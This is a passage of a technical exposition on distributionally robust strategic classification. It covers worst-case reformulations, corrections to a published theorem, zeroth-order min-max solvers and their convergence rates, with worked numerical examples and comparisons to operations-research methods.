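The proof needs an unsquared feature distance for this step. Suppose the distance were squared and the loss had slope $m$ in the score near the point. Moving the point by $r$ would then raise the loss by about $m\|\theta\|r$ and add a penalty of only $\alpha r^2$, so for any finite $\alpha$, the gain would exceed the penalty when $r$ is small enough. The adversary would therefore shift every point whose loss is not flat, and the supremum would no longer equal the loss at $b_i(\theta)$.

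### When it pays to change a label

Once $\alpha$ satisfies the constraint, the features stay at $b_i(\theta)$ and only the labels remain to be decided. A negative point has no choice and contributes its ordinary loss, $\phi(s_i) + s_i$. A positive point contributes whichever is larger, the loss with its own label or the loss with the changed label minus the price of changing it:

$$\max\{\phi(s_i) - s_i,\ \ \phi(s_i) + s_i - 2\alpha\kappa\} = \phi(s_i) - s_i + \max\{0,\ 2(s_i - \alpha\kappa)\}.$$

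Changing the label is worthwhile when $s_i > \alpha\kappa$. At the smallest permitted value for the logistic loss, $\alpha = 2\|\theta\|$, this means that the point lies inside the accepted region, more than $2\kappa$ from the decision boundary. The classifier is very confident about such a point, so a wrong label there causes a large loss.

The maximum with zero has a kink at $s_i = \alpha\kappa$, where the slope jumps. Yu and colleagues remove the kink with the identity

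$$\max\{0, 2a\} = a + |a| = a + \max_{|\gamma|\le 1}\gamma a.$$

Setting $a = s_i - \alpha\kappa$ turns the positive point's contribution into

$$\phi(s_i) - \alpha\kappa + \max_{|\gamma_i|\le 1}\gamma_i\,(s_i - \alpha\kappa).$$

The variable $\gamma_i$ is unrelated to the curvature $\gamma$ in Miller and colleagues' condition. The adversary chooses $\gamma_i = 1$ to change the label and $\gamma_i = -1$ to leave it unchanged.

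### The finite problem

Let $n_+$ be the number of positive agents. Adding up all the contributions gives

$$\min_{\theta,\alpha}\ \max_{|\gamma_i|\le 1}\ \left\{\alpha\left(\delta - \kappa\frac{n_+}{n}\right) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y_i=+1}\Big[\phi(\langle x_i,\theta\rangle) + \gamma_i(\langle x_i,\theta\rangle - \alpha\kappa)\Big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y_i=-1}\Big[\phi(s_i(\theta)) + s_i(\theta)\Big]\right\}$$

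subject to $(L+1)\|\theta\| \le \alpha$.

With ten features and 1,000 agents, half of them positive, the learner chooses eleven numbers and the adversary chooses 500. The objective is linear in the $\gamma_i$, and therefore concave in them. For fixed $\gamma_i$, a positive agent's term is convex because it is the sum of a convex function of a linear score and a linear function of $\theta$ and $\alpha$. A negative agent's term is $\phi(s)+s$ applied to a convex score, which is convex if $\phi(s)+s$ never decreases. Maheshwari and colleagues assume this condition, and the logistic loss satisfies it. The constraint defines a convex set, a cone in $\theta$ and $\alpha$.

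Working out the maximum over $\gamma_i$ by hand would leave a convex minimisation, but the kinks would return. Yu and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues both report that solving the smooth min-max version is faster. The constraints also suit this form, because projecting a point onto the cone and clipping each $\gamma_i$ to the interval from $-1$ to $1$ have explicit formulas.

### Errors in the printed theorem

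Theorem 5.3 as printed has $\alpha(\delta-\kappa)$ as its first term, without the share $n_+/n$. That is correct in Yu and colleagues' problem, where the adversary may change any label and every point therefore contributes $-\alpha\kappa$. Here the negative points contribute no such term. Writing $n_-$ for the number of negative agents, we have

$$\alpha(\delta - \kappa) = \alpha\left[\left(\delta - \kappa\frac{n_-}{n}\right) - \kappa\frac{n_+}{n}\right],$$

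so a program with the printed first term, and otherwise correct, would train with the radius $\delta - \kappa n_-/n$ instead of $\delta$. The synthetic experiments in the paper use $\delta = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, and about half the labels are negative, so the radius would fall to about $0.15$. If this radius is below zero, the problem has no solution at all, because raising $\alpha$ lowers the objective forever.

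In the appendix, only positive agents have $\gamma_i$ terms, as the algebra requires, but the statement in the main text places these terms outside the bracket that selects positive agents. Together with the printed first term, this replaces a negative agent's loss $\phi(s_i) + s_i$ with $\phi(s_i)$ whenever its score is below $\alpha\kappa$. For the logistic loss, $\phi(s) = \phi(-s)$, so the learner would incur the same loss for confidently rejecting a defaulter as for accepting one with the same confidence.

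The remaining error is in the constraint. The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and requires $\|\theta\| \le \alpha/(\beta+1)$. But the argument about moving features depends on how steep the loss is, and the proof in the appendix accordingly has $L+1$ instead of $\beta+1$. A smooth function can have an unbounded slope. For example, the function $\phi(s)$ that equals $s^2/2$ for positive $s$ and zero otherwise meets all the theorem's conditions on $\phi$, since it is convex, its slope changes at a rate of at most 1, and $\phi(s)+s$ never decreases. Yet for any nonzero $\theta$ the adversary can make the average loss arbitrarily large by moving a little probability mass very far, while the printed constraint allows a finite answer.

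The mistake has no effect for some versions of the logistic loss, such as $\log(1+e^{-2ys})$, for which $L$ and $\beta$ are both 1. For the doubled loss used here, however, $\beta$ is one half, and the printed constraint allows $\alpha$ to be as low as $1.5\|\theta\|$, when the minimum should be $2\|\theta\|$.

### Why negative labels stay fixed

The adversary may turn a repaid loan into a default, but not the reverse. Maheshwari and colleagues impose this rule to keep the problem convex-concave. They do not argue that negative labels are more reliable than positive ones.

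Without the rule, a negative agent whose label the adversary had changed would contribute $\phi(s_i) - s_i - 2\alpha\kappa$. For the logistic loss, $\phi(s)-s$ decreases as the score rises, while $s_i$ is convex in $\theta$ because the agent has manipulated its features. The loss can therefore become non-convex, as it can when positive agents respond.

For example, suppose a negative agent has one feature, $x = -4$, and response strength $\zeta = 0.5$, so its score is $-4\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2$. With $\alpha = 8$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, changing its label carries a penalty of 4. Under the doubled logistic loss, the agent's contribution after the change is about 8 at $\theta = 2$, 11 at $\theta = 3$ and 12 at $\theta = 4$. The contribution is therefore not convex in $\theta$, since a convex function with these values at $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = 4$ could be at most about 10 at $\theta = 3$.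 The adversary gains from the change in all three cases, because the agent's loss with its true label is close to zero.

Yu and colleagues do not need such a rule because their data points are not strategic. Every score is therefore linear in $\theta$, so the loss stays convex whichever way the label changes.

The rule makes the ambiguity set smaller, so the guarantee does not cover data in which some agents labelled $-1$ should have been $+1$. For example, a lender that had wrongly recorded some good borrowers as defaulters would not be protected against that error. By the same calculation as for positive points, the adversary gains from changing a negative label only if the agent, after responding, still lies more than $2\kappa$ inside the rejected region. If no agent lies that far inside, the rule does not change the worst-case loss.

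### A worked example

Suppose two agents have one feature each. The first has $x = 1$ and label $+1$, and the second has $x = -1$ and label $-1$. Set $\theta = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 1$. The losses below are ordinary logistic losses, which are half the doubled losses.

If neither agent responds, each has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.313$, which is also the average. When the negative agent responds, it moves from $-1$ to $-0.9$, which raises its loss to $0.341$ and the average to $0.327$.

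For the worst case, the constraint requires $\alpha \ge 2$. The positive agent has a score of 1, which is below $\alpha\kappa$, so the adversary leaves its label alone and sets $\gamma = -1$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ in the finite problem gives

$$2\,(0.2 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\phi(1) + 1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\phi(-0.9) - 0.9] \approx 1.054,$$

which is $0.527$ after halving. A higher price only makes the bound worse; $\alpha = 3$ gives $0.627$. So the agents' response adds $0.014$ to the average loss, and the possible error in predicting it adds $0.2$.

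No distribution reaches $0.527$, but the adversary can get arbitrarily close. Each of the following moves uses the whole budget of $0.2$. In the first, both agents move toward the wrong side of the boundary. In the others, a fraction of the total mass moves from the positive agent in the negative direction.

| Share of mass moved | Distance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.387 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.427 |
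| 1% | 20 | 0.514 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.526 |

The logistic loss is fairly flat for correctly classified points and approaches a slope of 1 for badly misclassified ones, so moving a point far adds more loss per unit of distance than moving it a little. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) constructs such worst cases for linear regression by moving a vanishing fraction of one data point toward infinity. This is an odd description of gaming, because almost everyone behaves as predicted while one applicant in a thousand reports a figure 200 units away. The worst-case loss is still a valid upper bound, but gaming that moves many people a short distance will usually lead to a smaller loss.

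The table also shows that the wrong constraint, which uses the smoothness constant, gives a false upper bound. It would let $\alpha$ fall to $1.5$, where the computed worst-case loss is $0.477$, but moving 1 per cent of the mass by 20 stays within the budget and produces a loss of $0.514$.

The amount of budget needed to change a label matters only when $\kappa$ is below one half. At $\kappa = 0.25$, changing a label uses $0.5$ of the budget per unit of mass, so the budget allows label changes on 40 per cent of the total mass, all of it from the positive agent. Each unit of mass relabelled raises the loss by exactly 1, and the worst-case loss is $0.727$.

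### Robustness as a penalty on large weights

In the example with $\kappa = 1$, the last step added exactly $\delta\|\theta\| = 0.2$ to the average loss. This holds more generally. If no positive agent lies more than $2\kappa$ inside the accepted region, the adversary never changes a label, the learner picks the lowest permitted price, and the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\log\left(1+e^{-\langle x_i,\theta\rangle}\right) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\log\left(1+e^{s_i(\theta)}\right)\right] + \delta\,\|\theta\|.$$

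This is the training objective of ordinary strategic classification plus a penalty on the size of the weights. For data that is not strategic, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed in 2015 that, as $\kappa$ tends to infinity, the worst-case problem becomes logistic regression with a norm penalty whose coefficient is the radius. Changing a label adds $\kappa$ to the distance in their metric and $2\kappa$ in the one used here.

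The larger the weights, the more the score changes when the features change, whatever the reason for the change. By discouraging large weights, the penalty makes the score less sensitive to all the features, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction even when the direction of the error is not known in advance.

In the example, a learner that assumes $\zeta$ is exactly $0.1$ chooses $\theta \approx 5.32$. With $\delta = 0.2$ it chooses $\theta \approx 1.28$, and from $\delta = 0.5$ onward it chooses zero, which gives everyone the same score. The learner accepts the negative agent when $-\theta + \zeta\theta^2$ is positive, that is, when the true response strength $\zeta$ exceeds $1/\theta$. This threshold is about $0.19$ for the first learner and $0.78$ for the robust learner with $\delta = 0.2$. If the true $\zeta$ is $0.1$, both classify everyone correctly, but the robust learner's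 average loss is $0.264$ instead of $0.042$ because its scores are closer to zero.

When some positive agents do lie more than $2\kappa$ inside the accepted region, label changes add a further term. As long as the budget covers all the profitable changes, this term is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\max\{0,\ \langle x_i,\theta\rangle - 2\kappa\|\theta\|\}.$$

It penalises confidence about positive agents specifically. The synthetic experiments of Maheshwari and colleagues are in this regime. They set $\kappa = 0.5$, which puts the threshold at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and draw the features from a standard normal distribution. For a classifier close to the true one, roughly a third of the positive agents lie beyond that distance, so the method does somewhat more in these experiments than add a norm penalty.

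Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper for keeping $\kappa$ finite. Setting $\kappa$ to infinity means assuming that every recorded label is correct, which they consider untenable in most applications. They also discuss the more common penalty on the squared norm, $\|\theta\|^2$, which their worst-case problem does not produce. For any fixed dataset and radius, however, some coefficient on the squared penalty gives the same classifier.

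The link also holds approximately beyond linear scores. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) identifies a broad class of losses for which Wasserstein robustness is asymptotically equivalent to penalizing the norm of the loss's gradient. The paper applies the idea to training neural networks that generate data.

Someone who already trains a strategic classifier can therefore get much of this robustness by adding $\delta\|\theta\|$ to the objective. In the derivation, $\delta$ is the average error in the predicted responses that the learner wants to withstand. A fair test of the robust method should also compare it with a strategic classifier that has an ordinary norm penalty, as well as one without a penalty.

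### Decision-dependent ambiguity sets in operations research

The same structure arises in operations research when a firm's decision changes the uncertainty it faces, as when a price changes demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* defines the ambiguity set in five ways: two use moments such as means and covariances, and the others use the Wasserstein distance, KL-type divergences and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions. In each case the paper replaces the inner maximum with a dual problem, as Maheshwari and colleagues do. But the resulting problems are often non-convex, and the paper refers readers to global optimisation techniques. Its stated aim is realistic modelling, and it leaves efficient algorithms to later work.

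The non-convexity arises because the dual multiplies dual variables by quantities that depend on the decision. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) studies a seller who chooses prices and stock for several products. The ambiguity set contains the demand distributions whose mean is within a fixed percentage of a forecast and whose second moment, the average squared demand, lies between set multiples of its forecast. Both forecasts depend on the seller's prices. Each limit on the mean adds a dual variable, which the dual objective multiplies by the forecast. Since the seller chooses the prices and the dual variables together, this is a product of two unknowns, which is not convex. Stock must also come in whole units, so the complete problem is non-convex and mixed-integer.

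The dual for strategic data initially contains a similar product, $\alpha\|x - b_i(\theta)\|$, in which $\alpha$ multiplies a distance that depends on the classifier. This product vanishes in the next step because, once $\alpha$ is large enough, the adversary leaves the features at $b_i(\theta)$ and the distance is zero. The response then appears only through the score $s_i(\theta)$, which the convexity lemma covers.

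This argument requires that the adversary can move features anywhere. If the features have limits, as credit scores do, a per-unit penalty on movement below $(L+1)\|\theta\|$ no longer gives the adversary an infinite gain, and the argument fails. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reformulate the problem for piecewise linear losses when the features must stay within a convex set. Their reformulation adds vectors $p$ and includes their inner products with the data points. These terms are linear when the data are fixed, but if a data point responds by moving to $x_i + \zeta\theta$, the inner product contains $\zeta\langle p,\theta\rangle$, again a product of two unknowns. Keeping the problem convex therefore means, in a sense, accepting the unrealistic applicant 200 units away.

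Other ambiguity sets rarely allow such a convenient cancellation. *Multistage Distributionally Robust Mixed-Integer Programming with Decision-Dependent Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2020) treats decisions made over several periods, such as where to open facilities when demand depends on their location. It derives exact mixed-integer linear programs for two types of moment set, but for a third it needs mixed-integer semidefinite programs, which also require certain matrices to be positive semidefinite. In ordinary robust optimisation, the worst case ranges over parameter values instead of distributions. Nohadani and Sharma showed that even there, the problem is NP-hard when the objective is linear and the set is a polyhedron that depends affinely on the decision.

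Rahimian and Mehrotra tested whether sets that depend on the decision are worth the extra difficulty by comparing them with sets that do not. For the pricing problem, the dependent sets reduced "postdecision disappointment", the amount by which a decision does worse on new data than the optimisation predicted, by up to 65 per cent on average. Costs on new data fell by up to 11 per cent for pricing and 7 per cent for facility location. However, the medium-sized and large pricing problems took between 2 and 25 times as long to solve, and the facility problems between 2 and 12 times as long. For comparison, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved their convex problem on 1,000 fixed data points in 9.2 seconds, against 2.1 seconds for plain logistic regression.

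In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that decision-dependent methods often produce mixed-integer programs and rely on particular assumptions about the ambiguity set. They avoid the product of unknowns by computing each new decision with the ambiguity set held fixed at the previous decision. Each round is then tractable for a much wider range of problems, but the process leads to a stable point instead of the optimum.

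Maheshwari and colleagues still target the optimum, and their finite problem is convex for any mixture of costs that satisfies the lemma. But to evaluate it, the learner needs $s_i(\theta)$ for every negative agent. If the learner does not know the agents' costs, it can obtain these scores only by deploying $\theta$ and observing the responses.

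## Solving the min-max problem by querying the agents

Maheshwari and colleagues designed their solver for a learner that can observe agents' responses but cannot calculate them. The solver takes small steps downhill in the learner's variables and uphill in the adversary's. Where it lacks a gradient, it estimates one from the agents' responses to slightly altered classifiers.

### Which gradients the learner can compute

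Write $J(\theta,\alpha,\gamma)$ for the objective of the finite problem. The learner can compute two of its three gradients exactly:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} = \delta - \kappa\frac{n_+}{n} - \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{y_i=+1}\gamma_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \gamma_i} = \frac{\langle x_i,\theta\rangle - \alpha\kappa}{n}.$$

They involve only the features of positive agents, who submit their true ones. The gradient in $\theta$ is a sum over all agents. A positive agent contributes $(\phi'(s_i)+\gamma_i)\,x_i/n$, which the learner also knows. A negative agent contributes $(\phi'(s_i)+1)\,\nabla s_i(\theta)/n$. The slope $\nabla s_i(\theta)$ includes the change in the agent's behaviour when the weights change, but a single response reveals only the score $s_i(\theta)$. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (Gao and Liu, 2025)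 describes the same obstacle in a more general problem: the chain rule brings in the derivative of a response function that the learner does not know.

The cost assumptions that make the problem convex also offer a way round this, which Maheshwari and colleagues do not use. Since the agent has already chosen its best move, a small change in $\theta$ alters its net gain $g^*$ at a rate equal to that move. The formula for the final score then gives

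$$\nabla s_i(\theta) = x_i + q\,(b_i(\theta) - x_i),$$

with $q = 2$ for quadratic costs. For example, an agent with $x = -1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$ submits $-0.9$ when $\theta = 1$. The formula gives $-1 + 2(0.1) = -0.8$, which is indeed the slope of the agent's score $-\theta + 0.1\,\theta^2$ at that point.

So a learner that knows $q$ and the true features can get the gradient from one response. It could find the true features by first deploying $\theta = 0$ to the same agents, as Miller and colleagues' two-stage method does, and find $q$ by doubling the weights, which multiplies the rise in the score by $2^q$. But this works only if costs are exactly homogeneous and agents respond exactly. Estimating the gradient from queries requires weaker assumptions, because the objective must be convex and smooth but doesn't need a particular formula.

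### Estimating the gradient from trial classifiers

Maheshwari and colleagues use Dong and colleagues' one-point estimate, $(d/r)\,J(\theta+rS)\,S$, where $S$ is a random unit vector and $r$ is a small query radius.

At $\theta = 1$, the contribution of the negative agent above has a true slope of $-0.463$ under the doubled logistic loss. With $r = 0.1$, if the learner tries $\theta = 1.1$, it observes a loss of $0.638$ and estimates the slope as $+6.38$. If it tries $0.9$, it observes $0.730$ and estimates $-7.30$. The estimates average to the true slope of $-0.463$, but each is more than ten times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign.

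A two-point estimate tries both classifiers and uses the difference,

$$\frac{d}{2r}\,\big[J(\theta+rS) - J(\theta-rS)\big]\,S,$$

which gives $-0.463$ immediately. With several features there is still some noise from the choice of direction, but the estimate no longer blows up when $r$ is small. The one-point estimate does, since its size grows like $d/r$. A larger $r$ reduces this noise but introduces a bias proportional to $r$, because the estimate then averages the slope over a wider region.

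### The optimistic correction

Descending in one variable while ascending in another can diverge even with exact gradients. The standard example is $\min_a \max_b\, ab$, whose only saddle point, where neither player gains by changing only its own variable, is $a = b = 0$. With step size $\eta$, plain descent-ascent updates $a$ to $a - \eta b$ and $b$ to $b + \eta a$. Each step moves the pair $(a, b)$ at a right angle to the direction of the saddle point, so the pair circles the saddle point and its distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step.

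Optimistic gradient descent-ascent replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This estimates the gradient at the next point by extrapolation. If both players could use the next gradient exactly, each step would divide the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ instead. The table shows the distance from the saddle point, starting at $a = 1$, $b = 0$, with $\eta = 0.3$.

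| Steps | Plain descent-ascent | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 2.37 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 5.60 | 0.14 |

A proximal step uses the next gradient. Yu and colleagues approximate this step with an inner loop whose length grows with $\log n$. The optimistic update avoids the inner loop because it only has to store the previous gradient.

### One pass through the data

At the start of each pass, or epoch, the learner shuffles the $n$ agents and then takes one step per agent. Let $u = (\theta,\alpha,\gamma)$, and let $\hat F_i(u)$ be the estimated gradient of agent $i$'s part of the objective, with the sign reversed for the adversary's variables. If $i$ is the current agent and $j$ the one before it, the $k$-th step is

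$$u_{k+1} = \Pi\Big[u_k - \eta\,\big(\hat F_i(u_k) + \hat F_j(u_k) - \hat F_j(u_{k-1})\big)\Big].$$

The last two terms are the optimistic correction, calculated for the previous agent. The learner already has the last term from the step before, so each step needs two agents to respond to one trial classifier. Maheshwari and colleagues print the estimator without the reversed sign. Using it as printed for all the variables would minimise over $\gamma$ as well.

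The projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted point. It clips each $\gamma_i$ to $[-1, 1]$ and enforces the constraint between $\theta$ and $\alpha$. With the doubled logistic loss, a step that ends at $\|\theta\| = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ violates $2\|\theta\| \le \alpha$, so the projection changes them to $0.6$ and $1.2$. After the last epoch, the learner returns the average of all the points it visited, weighted by step size.

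Shuffling the agents, rather than drawing one at random at every step, guarantees that each agent counts exactly once per pass. This provably helps for minimisation with exact gradients. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives an error of order $n/T^2$ after $T$ steps with reshuffling and $1/T$ without, so reshuffling reduces the error by a factor proportional to the number of passes. A faster rate of this kind requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and a large enough number of passes (*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, 2025). The min-max objective here is not strongly convex in all its variables, since it is only linear in $\gamma$.

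### The convergence theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Maheshwari and colleagues assumes that both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, and that each agent's part of the objective is convex in the learner's variables, concave in the adversary's, and smooth with bounded slope. It does not require strong convexity or strong concavity, while earlier zeroth-order min-max methods usually required at least one of the two.

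To apply it to strategic data, the learner must put an upper limit on $\alpha$, which the finite problem leaves unbounded. Smoothness also excludes some of the paper's example manipulation costs. If the cost is proportional to the cube of the distance moved, then $q = 1.5$, and the slope of the agent's score changes infinitely fast at $\theta = 0$.

In epoch $t$, counting from zero, the step size is roughly $\eta_0\,(t+1)^{-3/4}$ and the query radius is $r_0\,(t+1)^{-1/4}$. This choice balances the bias and noise of the one-point estimate, which add up like $\sum \eta_t r_t$ and $\sum \eta_t^2/r_t^2$ respectively. Both are sums of $1/t$, so they grow logarithmically, while the sum of the step sizes, $\sum \eta_t$, grows like $T^{1/4}$ over $T$ epochs. The average error therefore falls like $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. A two-point estimate does not become noisier as $r$ shrinks, so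 the learner can use a tiny $r$ and larger steps, and the error falls like $T^{-1/2}$.

The exact exponent is $-3/4 + \chi$ in the theorem and $-3/4 - \chi$ in the proof, where $\chi$ is a small number. Both lead to the same rate, but the theorem then understates the number of epochs. In the proof, this number is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4/(1-4\chi)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. At $\chi = 0.05$ that is $\varepsilon^{-5}$, whereas the theorem states $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

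A more serious weakness is the definition of error. With stars for a saddle point and tildes for the averaged output, the theorem bounds the expected value of

$$J(\tilde\theta,\tilde\alpha,\gamma^*) - J(\theta^*,\alpha^*,\tilde\gamma).$$

This gap compares each player's choice only against the other's saddle-point choice. In the game $ab$, both terms of the gap are zero for every $a$ and $b$, so every point counts as a perfect solution, although Maheshwari and colleagues state that the gap is zero only at saddle points. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gap, in which each player faces the opponent's best reply. In the same game, with $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, the stricter gap equals $|a| + |b|$. The weaker gap is less of a problem for strategic data. If the positive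 agents' features vary in every direction, the logistic loss is strictly convex in $\theta$, so a small gap still ensures that $\tilde\theta$ is close to $\theta^*$.

### What the rates mean for ten features

The table below shows how many epochs are needed for an error of $\varepsilon$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the values for $d = 10$, $n = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

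| Information | Epochs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-point estimates | $n^4d^8/\varepsilon^4$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Two-point estimates | $n^2d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Exact gradients | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^{7}$ |

Ten features multiply the first figure by a hundred million and the second by ten thousand. The theorem's $d$ actually counts both players' variables, so with 250 positive agents it would be 261. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend estimating only the gradient in $\theta$ and computing the others exactly. Their theorem does not cover this version, though the exact gradients should only reduce the noise.

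These figures are not predictions of how many epochs are needed in practice. In one experiment, Maheshwari and colleagues counted the samples needed to reach an error of $0.1$ with up to 2,000 agents and 25 features. The one-point formula gives about $2 \times 10^{28}$ epochs for the largest case, far more than a laptop could run, yet they ran all their experiments on one.

Other methods also have much better guarantees. According to *Projection-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Stochastic Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), optimistic descent-ascent with exact gradients of the whole objective needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps, the best possible rate. Each step uses every agent once, so it takes about as much work as an epoch, and the factor $n^2$ disappears. For solvers that use only values of the objective, Dorn and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Sadiev and colleagues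 that on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ evaluations are enough. With $d = 10$ estimated variables and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 evaluations of the whole objective, times a constant that depends on the smoothness of the problem and the size of the permitted region. The theorem of Maheshwari and colleagues adds a guarantee for a solver that queries agents one at a time in shuffled order.

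Whether querying the agents one at a time is an advantage depends on what a query involves. In a simulation, it is a function call, but a lender has to make real decisions with a trial classifier and wait for applicants to adapt to it. With 500 agents, one epoch uses 500 trial classifiers in sequence, which would take more than nine years at one week each. The lender could instead show the same trial classifier to all 500 applicants at once. By testing two classifiers per feature, one with a slightly higher weight on that feature and one with a slightly lower weight, it would get a nearly exact gradient after 20 deployments. This would take 10,000 responses, compared with 1,000 for the epoch of single steps, but only 20 weeks.

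Theoretical work rarely counts rounds of querying separately from individual calls. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) does, and reports finding no earlier zeroth-order work on constrained or saddle-point problems that did.

Both approaches also need the same agents to respond repeatedly. Drivers on a ride-sharing platform do this every day, but most people apply for a given loan once. Dong and colleagues' learner avoids this requirement because each agent in its sequence needs to respond only once.

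### Experiments with four variants

Maheshwari and colleagues tested which parts of the algorithm matter by comparing optimistic and ordinary descent-ascent, each with and without reshuffling. All four variants used zeroth-order estimates. The synthetic data had 500 or 1,000 agents and ten features, five of which agents could manipulate. Agents responded with $\zeta = 0.05$, a value the solver never used. They compared the variants using the gap defined above.

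Reshuffling helped. The optimistic method with reshuffling beat both variants without it, but it performed about as well as ordinary descent-ascent with reshuffling, and Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that more experiments would be needed to separate the two. They also repeated the runs on one set of 500 points from the same starting position. There the optimistic method with reshuffling was best on average, and the reshuffled variants fluctuated less from run to run. (In the paper's appendix, the pseudocode for the two ordinary variants has the sampling steps the wrong way round, although the update formulas are correct.)

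The optimistic correction is unlikely to help much here. It is the difference between two gradient estimates for the same agent, made with different random directions. With one-point estimates, most of that difference is noise, so it is a poor guide to how the gradient will change. The objective is also much less prone to cycling than $ab$, since the logistic loss is curved in $\theta$. Maheshwari and colleagues found the reference saddle point with plain descent-ascent, using exact gradients. Someone implementing the method could reasonably start with the ordinary version and reshuffling, although no convergence theorem covered that combination when the paper appeared, even with exact gradients.

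### Limits on what queries can achieve

Exact gradients in $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ do not remove the cost of estimating the one in $\theta$. Dorn and colleagues consider solvers that see exact values of the objective and may also request any number of exact gradients in one player's variables. They prove that such a solver still needs at least as many values as it would need to optimise the other player's variables alone. For smooth convex functions of $d$ variables, this is at least of order

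$$d\,\min\{d,\ 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}\},$$

with $\varepsilon$ measured relative to the scale of the problem. The bound holds for any randomised method, however cleverly it chooses its queries.

At $d = 10$ the explicit constants are so small that the bound guarantees only that four queries are needed, so it is mainly useful for showing how the number of queries grows with the number of features. It also applies only to solvers that use just values and those gradients. A learner who sees the features that agents submit has more information. Under the homogeneous cost model, the formula $x_i + q\,(b_i(\theta) - x_i)$ shows that one response per agent replaces all the queries needed to estimate a slope.

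### Learning the response while optimising

Gao and Liu use the submitted data in a less model-specific way. In each round, their learner deploys the current classifier and collects a batch of responses. It takes a descent-ascent step, using the derivative of its current estimate of the response function in the chain rule. It then updates the estimate with the new responses. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method finishes estimating the response before it optimises, whereas Gao and Liu's estimate keeps improving near the classifiers that the learner deploys.

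One of Gao and Liu's examples is a robust lender. All applicants, including those who would repay, may change their features, and the adversary changes how much weight each applicant has in the loss. Like a KL set, this covers changes in how common each kind of applicant is, but not new feature values. The method does not need convexity in $\theta$, so it need not assume that positive agents are honest, but it guarantees only a stationary point of the worst-case loss, where the slope is nearly zero, which may not be the best classifier. When the adversary's problem is concave but not strongly concave, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ gradient evaluations, where $\varepsilon$ now measures the remaining slope. The proof also assumes that the data shifts linearly with the decision, apart from random noise.

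*Trust Region Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Gao, Liu and Luo, 2025) drops the linear form. The learner samples classifiers in a small region around the current one, fits a linear response there, and uses the fit to choose a new classifier to deploy. If the measured loss falls by a large enough fraction of the predicted decrease, the learner accepts the new classifier and enlarges the region. Otherwise, it keeps the current classifier and shrinks the region. A response that curves over long distances causes little trouble because the linear fit only has to hold locally. The paper proves convergence to a stationary point but gives no rate, and it requires the objective to be strongly concave in the adversary's variable. The objective $J$ is linear in $\gamma$, so to meet this condition a learner would have to subtract a small multiple of $\|\gamma\|^2$,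 which slightly changes the problem.

*Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) also uses only queries, but requires neither smoothness nor convexity. It uses two-point estimates for both players and averages them over batches to reduce noise. The method could handle the hinge loss, or costs that make the agent's score change abruptly, but it too finds only approximately stationary points.

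### Robust learning from a stream of data

All of these solvers need several responses to nearby classifiers or several passes over the same agents. The method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) needs only one new observation per step. After each observation, it recentres the Wasserstein ball on all the data so far, computes a nearly worst-case distribution in the ball, and takes one downhill step against that distribution. The paper evaluates the averaged decision by its worst-case loss when the adversary may respond to it, so the guarantee avoids the weakness of the gap in Theorem 4.1. In a simulated inventory problem, the average excess loss fell from $0.026$ after 10 observations to about $0.000006$ after 10,000.

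Demand was the only uncertain quantity in that problem. For data with $m > 2$ dimensions and the unsquared Wasserstein distance used here, the guaranteed error after $T$ observations falls only as $T^{-1/m}$, ignoring logarithms. At $m = 10$, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. The theory also requires the loss to be a maximum of finitely many concave functions. The hinge loss has this form, but the logistic loss, which is convex in the features, does not.

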